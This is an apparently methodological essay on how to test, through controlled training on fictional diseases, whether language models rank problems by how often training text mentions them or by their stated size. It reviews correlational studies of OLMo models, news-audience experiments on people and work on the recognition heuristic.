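# Controlled training experiments on whether language models judge an issue's importance by how often it is mentioned or by how large it is

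## What the experiment is for, and why correlations cannot replace it

Large language models learn to predict text by training on vast amounts of human writing, and people ask them which of the world's problems deserve money and attention. Suppose one problem kills 50 people a year and appears in 100,000 of a model's training documents, while another kills 50,000 a year and appears in only 500. Which will the model rank as more important?

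Some passages in the training text give the death tolls, but the text as a whole covers the smaller problem two hundred times as much as the larger one. The model's answer could depend on either the death tolls or the amount of coverage. Researchers can find out which with a controlled training experiment. They prepare training text in which how often a problem appears is unrelated to how large the text says it is, train a model on it, and then ask the model what matters most.

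In these experiments, an issue is any real or fictional problem that a model can rank by importance. Its mention count is the number of times it appears in the training text. This count is hard to interpret without its unit (documents, passages or occurrences of the name), since a single article can name a disease forty times. An issue's mention share is its mentions as a fraction of all the text, or of all mentions of issues. Its stated magnitude is the size given in the training text, such as deaths per year, which may differ from the true size. An importance judgment is the model's answer when it is asked to choose, rate, rank or fund issues by how much they matter.

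The answer matters in practice because people do not write about problems in proportion to their size. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared the causes of death in films with the ten leading causes in United States mortality statistics for 2021, and found that films strongly over-represent suicide and, to a lesser degree, accidents. If a model judges importance by how often a problem is mentioned, such distortions carry over into its advice, and anyone who can publish enough text about a problem can make the model rate it as more important. If it judges by stated magnitude, a few documents with the right figures might be enough to correct its judgment.

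### How training could put a judgment into a model

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model. The model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) through trillions of tokens of text. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Nothing in this procedure refers to importance, but an issue with 100,000 documents has 200 times as many chances to change the weights as an issue with 500. Mention count can therefore affect the model directly, while an issue's stated magnitude can affect it only through passages that give the number.

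Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model, usually on much less text. Post-training is the work after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of its answers. It can change how a model judges, which makes it harder to trace a chatbot's priorities back to its pretraining text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) followed two models from their pretrained to their final versions as they picked the more creative of two texts. One measure was how much a model's picks depended on the order of the texts. For OLMo-2, the results for the two orders differed by an average of 0.15 in the pretrained version and 0.37 in the final one. Someone who had tested only the final version could easily have attributed all of this order dependence to pretraining.

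Three more terms describe a training run. An epoch is one full pass through the text, so a model trained for two epochs processes each mention twice. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the documents, so the same text yields a somewhat different model when the seed changes. A gap between two models trained on different texts is therefore evidence about the texts only if it exceeds the gaps that seeds alone produce. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), a study of how models learn to compare things such as the areas of countries, trained every model for two epochs with three seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that researchers save partway through a run. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares which words a model scores highest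 at step 1,000 and at step 9,578 of the same run. With checkpoints, a researcher can see whether mention count affects a model's answers early in training and stops doing so later.

### Why size and attention are hard to tell apart

People tend to write more about larger problems. A war that kills a hundred thousand people produces more text than one that kills a hundred, and the same is loosely true of diseases and disasters. So in ordinary text, an issue's size and how often it is mentioned rise together, and a model that judges importance by either one will look as if it uses both.

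A little algebra shows how badly this can mislead. Let *m* be the logarithm of an issue's mention count and *s* the logarithm of its magnitude, and let the correlation between them be ρ. Suppose that a model's judgment *j* depends on *m* alone, plus noise unrelated to *s*. Then

corr(*j*, *s*) = ρ × corr(*j*, *m*).

If ρ is 0.8 and corr(*j*, *m*) is 0.9 (illustrative values), the judgments correlate with size at 0.72, although size plays no part in them. A researcher who had measured only size would conclude that the model weighs problems sensibly. Likewise, if a model attended only to size, a researcher who had measured only mentions would conclude that it judges importance by publicity.

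Published audits of finished models often have this problem. *Survey and Improvement Strategies for Gene Prioritization with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models asked to pick out disease-causing genes rank a gene higher the more submissions it has in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants. This may well be a bias towards much-studied genes, as the paper suggests, but a gene can also collect submissions because it causes a lot of disease, which would be some reason to rank it higher. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the question of issue importance. It examines how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, and traces their priorities to public discourse, where the housing crisis and youth unemployment feature far more than pensions or structural health spending. Because the pattern recurs across countries and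 models, the paper infers that it "originates in the training data". Recurrence does point to some common cause, but that cause could also be similar post-training at several companies, or a shared (and possibly correct) estimate of where extra money does most good. The study did not vary the discourse to see whether the budgets changed, so it cannot separate these explanations.

The usual way to separate the effects of mention frequency and size is to put both into a regression. When the correlation ρ between them is 0.8, each coefficient's sampling variance is 2.8 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.95 it is about ten times. Including more issues would reduce the variance, but not many real problems have decent figures for both quantities.

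Measurement error is worse, because more data does not cure it. Anyone with access to the corpus can count mentions almost exactly, but the size of a problem like loneliness or soil erosion has no obvious measure. Suppose a model attends only to size, ρ is still 0.8, and 40 per cent of the variance in the researcher's measure of size is error. The regression then gives a standardised weight of 0.45 to size and 0.52 to mentions. Because mentions are measured more accurately, they receive some of the weight that belongs to size, and the model appears to rely more on mentions than on size.

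Variables left out of the regression can also mislead. Issues that are mentioned often also appear in more texts that call them urgent, so a model that only repeated its sources' opinions would look as if it were counting mentions. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) shows how much a single correction can change a finding. It examined ten reward models, which score answers during post-training. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to words that are more frequent in English. But positive words are more frequent overall, and once the paper adjusted for this, only two of the ten still showed a significant effect. For "worst", the adjustment raised the number from seven to eight.

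In a training experiment, the researcher removes the correlation ρ between mention count and stated magnitude instead of adjusting for it. A crossed design pairs every level of mention count with every level of stated magnitude, so ρ is zero by construction. The researcher also knows the stated magnitude exactly because they wrote it.

### Popularity judgments in the OLMo models

The best correlational evidence on mention counts concerns popularity. Most companies keep their training text secret, so outsiders cannot count what is in it. The OLMo family of models is an exception because its entire training text is public. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of that text. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, locations, organisations, works of art and products)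 from Wikidata, an open database linked to Wikipedia, and counted how often each entity's name and unambiguous aliases occur. For each type, they kept the 200 entities with the lowest counts and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000.

They then tested two models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 32 billion. In the direct method, the model scored an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three answers. In the pairwise method, the model picked the more popular of two entities, and the researchers took the majority answer from three tries. They turned the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a score so that the gap between two scores predicts which will win. They used Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024 as an outside measure of popularity. The table gives the average rank correlations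 with mention count that Mozafari and colleagues report; a value of 1 means that two orderings agree completely.

| Measure | All entities | 200 least mentioned per type | 200 most mentioned per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct score, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Direct score, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise choice, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
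| Pairwise choice, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The headline pairwise figures, 0.737 and 0.795, look high in large part because of the sampling. The researchers left out the 4,600 entities in the middle of each type, so a model could score 0.75 just by telling famous entities from obscure ones and ordering the entities within each half at random. The two right-hand columns better show how closely the judgments follow mention count in detail. The pairwise correlations there run from 0.28 to 0.51, which is a real but much looser relationship.

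The paper also claims that the models' judgments align more closely with mention count than with Wikipedia popularity. Supporting this requires the correlation between the judgments and page views, which the paper never reports. Its table gives only correlations with mention count, so it compares how well the judgments track mentions with how well page views track mentions. Among the 400 people, mention count correlates at 0.837 with the 32B model's pairwise ranking and at 0.820 with page views, so the correlation between the ranking and page views could be anywhere from 0.37 to just under 1. The claim may be true, and someone could check it with the data Mozafari and colleagues have released, without running a model again.

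None of this would settle the question about issues, even if every figure were sound, because popularity is itself a matter of attention. When a user asks which of two singers is more popular, how often people have written about each is close to the right answer, so a model that relies on it does well. But the same cue is at best a proxy when a user asks which of two diseases matters more. Models can also use popularity where it is irrelevant. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) treats it as a possible shortcut when models compare entities on numerical facts, but judging importance is different from comparing numerical facts too.

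These results are also only correlational. Famous people have more mentions, more page views and more sentences that call them famous, and the models could have learned from any of these. Both models were also post-trained on text that was not included in the count. Mozafari and colleagues suggest studying topics and claims in future work.

### Experiments on news audiences

Political scientists had the same difficulty studying people decades earlier. In 1972 McCombs and Shaw found that the problems voters thought most important were the ones their media covered most, and many similar studies followed. Ten years later, researchers still disagreed about whether the media led the public or followed it. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, ran experiments in which they edited the news that participants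 watched.

The researchers recruited residents of New Haven, Connecticut, for 20 dollars each. On the first day the participants rated the importance of eight national problems. On each of the next four days they watched an edited newscast that they believed was the previous evening's network broadcast. The researchers had recorded the broadcast, cut some stories and spliced in older ones on a chosen problem. They randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to conditions. The day after the last newscast, the participants rated the problems again. Four questions per problem gave an importance score from 4 to 20, and the researchers measured change as the difference between a person's second score and the score predicted from the first.

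In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories on weaknesses in American defence, 18 minutes in total, and 15 saw none. The average importance rating for defence rose by 0.90 among viewers and fell by 0.79 among the others, a gap of 1.69 points that was significant on a one-tailed test. None of the other seven problems showed a significant effect. Defence rose from sixth to second in the viewers' ranking. The second experiment had three groups of 14 or 15 people, each shown steady coverage of one problem and none of the other two. The rating for pollution rose by 1.53 in the group that saw pollution stories and fell slightly in the other groups. The rating for defence rose by 0.76 in the group that saw defence stories. Inflation had the most coverage, with eight stories and 21 minutes, but its rating barely changed because it started at an average of 18.5 out of 20, which left almost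 no room to rise. The same would happen with any issue that a language model already rates at the top of the scale.

The groups were tiny, and 72 people alone would not justify how well known the result is. Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters* later reported a longer series of experiments and reached the same conclusion, that issues with extended coverage become more important to viewers. A more serious weakness for the present question is that the added stories made defence problems sound severe as well as mentioning defence more often. They reported that Soviet forces were superior and that American recruits could not handle advanced equipment. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of mention count from the effect of described severity.

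Viewers who remembered more of the stories did not change their ratings more, as they should have if the ratings had changed because viewers learned more. Iyengar and colleagues found correlations between recall and later importance of −0.13 in the first experiment and −0.20 in the second, neither significant. Viewers who listed more objections to the stories did shift less (−0.40 over the second experiment as a whole), and these were mostly people who knew a lot about politics. With so few participants, the null result for recall is weak evidence, but the measurement is worth copying. The equivalent for a language model is magnitude recall, meaning whether the trained model can report an issue's stated magnitude when asked directly. Without this measurement, we can't distinguish a model that doesn't use a figure in its ranking from one that never learned the figure.

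King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, ran their experiments outside the laboratory, with working news outlets. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. For each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write on one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks for which they predicted similar news, then randomly chose one of them for the articles. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, and each time the outlets published about three extra articles.

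Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 more posts in the policy area than they otherwise would have. King and colleagues express this as an increase of 62.7 per cent relative to an average day's volume, which is 10.4 per cent of the week's. They did not measure how important people thought the subject was. Because the week was chosen at random, problems such as unemployment or water pollution were no worse, on average, in the weeks with the articles than in the weeks without, yet people wrote more about them. Some of the variation in mention count therefore comes from editors' choices and is unrelated to the size of the problem.

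Later work suggests that coverage does not change every kind of opinion. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, ran four experiments with a major outlet on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Editorial decisions had large effects on what readers knew but approximately none, at least in the short term, on their political attitudes and policy preferences. An importance rating is neither a political attitude nor a policy preference, so the finding does not contradict the television experiments. But it makes it less safe to predict language models' behavior by analogy with human audiences.

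### The nearest test in a language model

No published study appears to have trained a language model on text that varies how often an issue is mentioned independently of its stated magnitude, and then measured the model's judgments of importance. Eight searches of preprints posted since mid-2024 found none, but they did not cover blogs and forums, so an informal attempt may exist.

The closest study, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026), tests repetition inside the prompt. Four models each played a social media user scrolling through five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the fifteen others appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated on a scale of 1 to 7 the repeated statement and three it had not yet seen. The study collected 336,000 ratings across 100 statements, with separate runs for truth, importance,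 interest and sentiment.

The effect of repetition on rated importance varied between models, even among models of similar size. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements 1.18 points more important than unseen ones, and Gemma-3-4b rated them 0.61 points more important. GPT-5-nano showed no difference, and Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements 0.15 points less important. An earlier study by Griffin and colleagues, using a now-obsolete OpenAI model, found that repetition raised ratings of truth but not of importance. The surrounding posts, drawn at random, accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves did.

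Where the effect occurred, it was strongest for statements with low initial importance ratings, as with the television viewers and inflation. In Bouleimen and colleagues' regression for Gemma at the higher of two randomness settings, repetition adds about two points to the rating of a statement rated 2 when unseen and subtracts about 0.2 from one rated 6.

The statements in this study included no magnitudes, so it did not test the effect of repetition against that of size. It compared five appearances with none, which does not show what a tenfold difference in mentions would do. The repetition was also in the prompt rather than in the training data, so it did not change the model's weights. A model rating a statement at the end of a conversation can still read every earlier copy of it, but a model trained on 100,000 documents that mention an issue cannot consult them and has only the weights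 they helped to set.

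## Stating the rival explanations and what each predicts

If a model ranks the little-covered problem that kills 50,000 people a year above the much-covered one that kills 50, its choice does not follow mention count alone. But mention count may still have had a weaker effect in the opposite direction, which a comparison of these two issues cannot reveal. The simplest crossed design therefore adds two more issues, a much-covered one that kills 50,000 and a little-covered one that kills 50. In this example, all four are fictional diseases, so that the model knows nothing about them from elsewhere, and all figures are illustrative.

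| | 50 deaths a year | 50,000 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 documents | little-covered small issue | little-covered large issue |
| 100,000 documents | much-covered small issue | much-covered large issue |

Two issues in the same column have the same death toll, so a preference between them shows the effect of mention count. Comparing two issues in the same row, which have the same coverage, shows the effect of stated magnitude. The row comparison also checks the whole experiment, because a model that doesn't prefer the larger of two equally covered issues either never learned the figures or doesn't use them. The most important comparison is between the little-covered large issue and the much-covered small one, because the two explanations predict opposite preferences.

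### Five explanations

A model might choose whichever issue its training text mentions most often. This could happen if training on a name many times makes the name a more probable continuation of almost any sentence, including "the most serious of these diseases is". Or the model might choose the issue with the largest stated magnitude, regardless of how often each issue is mentioned.

The model might also use both mentions and size. Suppose it prefers whichever issue has the higher score *j* = *am* + *bs*, with *m* and *s* as before but in base-10 logarithms. The little-covered large issue is ahead by 3 on size (a factor of 1,000) and behind by 2.3 on mentions (a factor of 200). The model therefore prefers it if 3*b* is greater than 2.3*a*, which means the weight on mentions is less than about 1.3 times the weight on size. Testing one pair of issues shows only whether the ratio *a*/*b*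 is above or below 1.3. Estimating the ratio, and from it the exchange rate between mentions and size, requires a regression on many pairs.

The other two explanations are easy to confuse with plain reliance on counts. The model might rank issues by size, with mentions mattering only because it learns the sizes of frequently mentioned issues better. Or it might use coverage as evidence of importance when it has not learned an issue's size, much as a person might assume that a disease they have often heard of is serious.

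| Explanation | Ranked first of the four | Little-covered large issue against much-covered small issue |
|---|---|---|
| Choice follows mention count | The two much-covered issues, tied | Much-covered small |
| Choice follows stated magnitude | The two large issues, tied | Little-covered large |
| Both contribute | Much-covered large | Depends on the weights |
| Mentions only help the model learn the magnitude | The two large issues, tied, if it knows every figure; much-covered large if it knows only the much-covered issues' figures | Little-covered large if it knows both figures; otherwise depends on its guess |
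| Coverage is evidence when the magnitude is unknown | The two large issues, tied, if it knows every figure; the two much-covered issues, tied, if it knows none | Little-covered large if it knows both figures; much-covered small if it knows neither |

If the model picks a large issue with little coverage over a small one with heavy coverage, it is not choosing by mention count alone. If it picks the small issue, it is not choosing by stated magnitude alone. Either result is consistent with several explanations, and distinguishing them requires controlling what information the model has about the figures.

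### When mentions help the model learn the figure

Models know more about things that people write about more, but the relationship is fairly loose. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 140 models on 345 researchers and found a correlation of 0.575 between a researcher's citations and how often the models recognised them. Even among researchers with an h-index of at least 50 (50 papers with at least 50 citations each), the average recognition rate was only 0.55. The paper interprets this to mean that recognition depends on how often the specific fact appears in the training text rather than on general prominence, though it did not measure that frequency directly. If that is right, an issue's total mention count and the number of documents giving its death toll could have quite different effects.

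Suppose each issue has exactly 500 documents that give its death toll, and the much-covered issues have another 99,500 that mention the disease without any figure. If mentions matter only because the model learns the figure from them, the extra documents should do little. If the model chooses by mention count, they should raise the issue's rank as much as any other mentions. The researcher still has to measure how well the model recalls the death tolls, because the figure appears in every document about a little-covered issue but in only one of every 200 about a much-covered one, and the extra text could make it harder to retrieve.

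Analysing only the issues whose figures the trained model can report is a useful alternative, but the results are harder to interpret. Any little-covered issues that pass this recall test may be unusual, perhaps because they have distinctive names or memorable figures, and whatever made them easy to learn could also affect how important the model judges them to be.

There is another way to tell the two explanations apart, which needs no extra documents. Imagine a model that has learned both much-covered figures and neither of the little-covered ones. For a disease without a figure, it might guess something typical, say 1,600 deaths, which is about midway between 50 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale. It would then rank the little-covered small issue *above* the much-covered small one, whose toll it knows to be only 50. So if mentions only help the model learn magnitudes, more of them should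 raise the rank of large issues and lower the rank of small ones. If choice follows mention count, more mentions should raise both. (This depends on the guess. A model that assumed every unfamiliar disease was trivial would not show the reversal.)

### When coverage stands in for a missing figure

If a model treats coverage as evidence of an issue's size, mention count should stop affecting its judgments once it knows the sizes. The simplest way to test this is to put the death tolls in the question. If the model still favours much-covered issues, it is not using coverage to estimate an unknown size. The opposite condition leaves the death tolls out of the training text altogether. Extra mentions then can't help the model learn them, so a preference for much-covered issues must come either from the counts themselves or from an inference that coverage indicates size.

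In practice a model will often half-know a figure. Let ρ again be the correlation between *m* and *s* in ordinary text, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose also that the model recalls the size as *r*, which is the true value plus a random error with variance σ². If all of these quantities are normally distributed, the best estimate of the size is

[(1 − ρ²)*r* + σ²ρ*m*] / (1 − ρ² + σ²).

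With perfect recall, σ² is zero and mentions get no weight. With no recall, the estimate is ρ*m*. With partial recall, taking ρ = 0.7 and σ² = 0.25 as illustrative values, the weights are 0.67 on the recalled figure and 0.23 on mentions. A model that made this sensible estimate would look exactly like one in which both mentions and magnitude contribute for their own sake. Separating the two requires comparing issues whose figures the model recalls with different accuracy. The weight on mentions should shrink towards zero as recall improves if the model uses them only to make up for missing knowledge, but not if mentions have an influence of their own.

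A similar shrinking appears when models compare numerical facts. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for each length. The researchers selected questions so that an entity's popularity, its position in the prompt, its association with words such as "longest" and the correctness of the model's own figures varied independently. Models were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 times as likely to answer correctly when the larger entity was also the more popular one. The paper also compared answers that followed the model's own figures with answers that followed surface cues such as popularity. Models with 32 billion parameters tended to follow their figures when these were more accurate and further apart. Accuracy and distance made little difference in the smallest models, which relied on the cues even when they had the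 numbers.

The larger models therefore behaved a little as if they used cues to make up for missing figures, and the smaller ones as if they used cues whether or not figures were missing. This evidence is weaker than a training experiment would give, because the study measured popularity by page views rather than mentions in the training text, and its surface cues also included position and word association. But it does show that a model can have learned the figures and still not use them, because in all ten models the ranking implied by the model's own figures was more accurate than its direct choices.

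Asking which issue matters least can show whether a model relies on counts in a cruder way, choosing frequent names just because they are more probable outputs. Such a model should choose the much-covered issue whether asked which matters most or which matters least. A model that takes coverage as a sign of importance should switch to the little-covered issue when asked which matters least. People tend to switch. In *Time to Decide*, participants who recognised two of three names picked a recognised one 86 per cent of the time when asked for the largest and 52 per cent when asked for the smallest. Random choice would give 67 per cent in both cases.

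In language models, the cruder kind may dominate early in training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* found that, at the first public checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, mention frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in eight of nine tasks that asked for the smaller entity. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was responding to frequency rather than to partial knowledge of the task. However, the paper measures how much worse predictions of the model's choices become when frequency is left out, and the result would be just as high if the model consistently picked the *less* frequent entity. A repeat of the test with issues should therefore report the direction of the preference as well as its strength.

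### Whether relying on frequency is a mistake

Psychologists have argued over the same question about people for fifty years. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called ease of recall an "ecologically valid clue" because frequent events are generally easier to remember, but other things also make events memorable. In one experiment, people heard the names of 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Later work on risk, described in *CogBias (2026)*, found that people overestimate memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides.

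The case for frequency comes from *Models of Ecological Rationality* (Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 2002), which studied the recognition heuristic, the rule that if you recognise only one of two things, you should infer that it is the larger. To see why this might work, Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The count correlated with population at 0.70, and the correlation for American cities in the German newspaper *Die Zeit* was 0.72. Someone who knows only how often two cities are in the news should therefore guess that the one with more coverage is larger. Exceptions such as Essen and Dortmund are large but got little coverage, and Chicago residents tended not to recognise them.

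Goldstein and Gigerenzer also ran something close to a mention-count experiment on people. Once a week for four weeks, sixteen residents of Munich judged which of two American cities was larger, so they repeatedly saw names that had been new to them. In the fourth week, when they chose between one of these names and a completely new one, they picked the repeated name 74.3 per cent of the time. They had learned nothing about the cities' populations in the sessions, so repetition alone made them more likely to pick a city as larger. We can't tell whether they were inferring size from familiarity or were just drawn to names they had seen.

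Both sides accept that coverage is usually an informative sign of an issue's size and sometimes a misleading one. They differ mainly on how often people rely on it when it misleads. Whether it is reasonable for a language model to rely on coverage depends on what the model knows. If it has read only the names of two diseases, and coverage tracked size in its earlier training text, favouring the much-covered one is a reasonable guess. This is true even if the researcher has secretly broken the link between coverage and size, although the guess will then be wrong half the time. A small model trained from scratch only on text in which coverage and size are unrelated has never seen coverage track size. If it still favours much-covered issues, the reason cannot be that it learned to treat coverage as a sign of size.

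Relying on frequency is clearly a mistake when a model has learned that the little-covered issue is larger but still ranks it as smaller. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) state in *The recognition heuristic* that the heuristic does not apply when people know the answer or can deduce it, so it cannot justify relying on frequency here.

I don't think one of the 2002 experiments shows people making this mistake, although it may seem to. American students learned that German cities with a major-league football team are usually larger than cities without one. When they then compared a city they recognised, but knew had no team, with one they had never heard of, they chose the recognised city in 273 of 296 cases. That was sensible, because on the figures they were given, the football information alone implied only about a 56 per cent chance that the unknown city was larger, while recognition was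 right about 80 per cent of the time for similar students judging German cities. A model that has learned the two death tolls has far stronger evidence about size than the students had from the football information.

### Why magnitude is not the whole of importance

Even a model that has learned both death tolls can rank the smaller problem higher without making an error. It may rate the smaller problem as more tractable (easier to solve), so that the same money saves more lives. A disease that kills mostly children may seem worse than one that kills slightly more people in their nineties. Urgency also matters, and an outbreak that doubles every month can deserve attention before a larger but stable problem. If the stated magnitude counts cases rather than deaths, severity per person can outweigh the number of cases, since a million colds are less serious than a thousand strokes.

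This complicates the test that includes death tolls in the question. The model is told how many people die, but it could still take heavy coverage as a sign that a problem is urgent or getting worse. Coverage might also count against an issue. If the question is where to spend the next million dollars, a model might infer that a much-covered disease already has plenty of donors and that the money would do more good if spent on a neglected one. The same model could then favour much-covered issues when rating importance and little-covered ones when allocating money, without being inconsistent.

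One remedy is to hold the other considerations equal. Every issue's documents would give its magnitude in the same unit and describe the same age groups, the same cost of saving a life and the same trend over time. Leaving these details out does not hold them equal, because the model may infer them from the disease's name or how much it is covered. If the details are included, the model may still learn them better for issues with more coverage, which is a smaller version of the original problem, so the researcher should test recall of them too.

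The alternative is to state the criterion in the question, for example by asking which disease is more important judged only by deaths per year. This leaves much less room for defensible disagreement, but it also makes the task close to comparing two remembered numbers. It is better to ask both the open question and this one. Suppose a model picks the smaller, heavily covered issue on the open question but the larger, rarely covered one when told to judge by deaths. It can evidently recall and compare the death tolls, so its open answer must rest on something else, which could be coverage or one of the considerations above. If it picks the smaller issue both times, the researcher should check whether it recalls the death tolls correctly.

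## Writing a corpus of fictional issues

To check whether a model recalls a death toll correctly, researchers need to know what its training text contained about it. For real diseases this is hard to find out. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that searching for an exact phrase gives only a minimum count, because a sentence reprinted with a different kind of quotation mark is a different sequence of tokens. The search also misses passages that make the same point in other words, as Su, Wu and colleagues point out in *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026). And training an existing model on more text about malaria adds to an unknown amount that the model has already processed.

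Invented diseases avoid these problems, because the researcher sets both how many documents mention each disease and how many deaths they attribute to it. Researchers already use invented facts to study how models learn. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented people, partly to control precisely how often each fact appears. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) added 2,048 invented facts to pretraining text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They split the facts into 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in one language and the same four levels in another. With no exposures, accuracy was around chance, so the models had no other source for the facts. The experiment varied exposure in two languages rather than exposure and size, and it tested recall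 rather than judgments of importance.

A model may treat invented problems as fiction. This would matter little if it ranked all the invented diseases equally far below real ones, since the experiment compares the invented diseases only with each other. But the model probably discounts diseases more as the stated death toll rises. An unfamiliar disease that kills 1,000 people a year is believable, but one that kills a million is much less so, since the pretraining data would probably mention it if it were real. This uneven discounting would weaken the effect of stated magnitude and make mention count look more important by comparison.

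Realistic documents may help keep a model from treating invented problems as fiction. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and social media feeds about invented events, and avoided science fiction and fantasy. No published test seems to show whether this is enough. The researcher can ask the trained model whether each disease is real and check whether its answers vary with the death toll. The problem should be smaller in a small model trained from scratch, because it has learned much less that could contradict the documents.

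### Sixteen diseases in a grid

An illustrative design uses sixteen fictional diseases, one for each combination of document count and annual deaths. Each disease appears in 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 documents and kills 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 people a year. Because both scales rise in tenfold steps, it is easy to see how many steps in deaths offset one step in documents when the model judges importance.

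The sixteen diseases form 120 pairs. In 24 pairs the diseases differ only in how many documents mention them, and in another 24 only in how many people they kill. In 36 pairs one disease has both more documents and more deaths. In the remaining 36, one disease has more documents and the other more deaths, so mention count and stated magnitude predict opposite choices.

The corpus needs 4 × (10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000) = 44,440 documents about the diseases. At 500 tokens each, they come to about 22 million tokens, or 2 per cent of the 1.1 billion tokens of text in the small-model experiments of *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. The four most-mentioned diseases account for 90 per cent of the documents, so a pilot that leaves them out and stops at 1,000 documents per disease needs only a tenth of the writing.

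A 2 per cent share of invented text is small compared with similar work. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 5 per cent invented text and 95 per cent ordinary web text. When they tried 50 and 100 per cent, the models seemed only to memorise the documents word for word, without ever getting better at predicting related ones they had not trained on.

### Whether ten documents can teach a death toll

Ten documents may be too few for a model to learn anything about a disease. The smallest non-zero number of exposures in Gaber and colleagues' grid was 20. In their checks, each tenfold increase in exposures raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) treats learning as a curve that plots recall against the number of times a model has encountered a fact, because there may be no clear point at which the model has learned it.

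Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much small models could store about invented people. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. Sixteen death tolls would use only a tiny fraction of even a small model's capacity, so capacity isn't the obstacle here.

The text surrounding the fictional issues may interfere with learning facts that are rarely mentioned. In one test, seven-eighths of the training tokens were filler about other invented people, drawn from so large a population that each appeared less than once on average. The models' capacity for the useful facts, which each appeared 100 times, fell by a factor of up to 20. There was no loss when the same amount of filler repeatedly described only 1,000 people. Ordinary web text contains both serial numbers that occur once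 and facts that occur in millions of variations, so its effect on a rarely mentioned death toll is hard to predict.

Evidence from larger models that have already been pretrained is more encouraging. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such models further on recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports. At small batch sizes (less text per adjustment of the weights), repeating a document improved performance up to about 20 exposures, so the first ten must have taught the model something. But those exposures came in consecutive training steps. In the sixteen-disease corpus, ten documents would be scattered over a whole training run, so the model could forget some of what it learned from one before it reached the next. *Rewriting History* (2025) found that adding documents about a fact consistently helps models learn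 it but doesn't guarantee that they will.

A small model trained from scratch will therefore probably not learn a death toll from ten documents. Ten can still be the lowest level of mention count, because the experiment needs some obscure diseases, but the researcher may need more than ten documents to teach each death toll.

### Names, circumstances and filler

A model assigns a probability to each token of its answer in turn, so a disease name that takes five tokens may be a less probable answer than one that takes two, just because it is longer. The sixteen names should therefore have the same number of letters and tokens. Each should also start with a different token, so that documents about one disease don't train the model to produce the beginning of another's name. "Dorvane disease" and "Kelmire disease" might work, if the model's tokeniser splits them into the same number of tokens.

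Names also have associations. "Mortavex" sounds deadlier than "Lumibel", and an existing model might rank it higher without having read anything about it. A researcher could check for this by adapting a procedure from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who asked the model that had written their documents to answer each test question without seeing the document, and used only the questions it could not answer. The researcher would ask an existing model which of two names belongs to the more serious disease, and replace any name the model picks too often or too rarely.

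No invented name should occur in the rest of the corpus, and the researcher can check this with a search. Because a broken search also returns zero results, *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* starts every batch of searches with a phrase known to be present, "It is a truth universally acknowledged".

The diseases should be equally severe for the people who catch them, affect the same age groups and occur in the same region. If each disease kills the same proportion of its patients, the number of cases is proportional to the number of deaths. The sixteen diseases together kill 4.44 million people a year, far too many for an invented town or a small country, so the simplest choice is to make them all worldwide.

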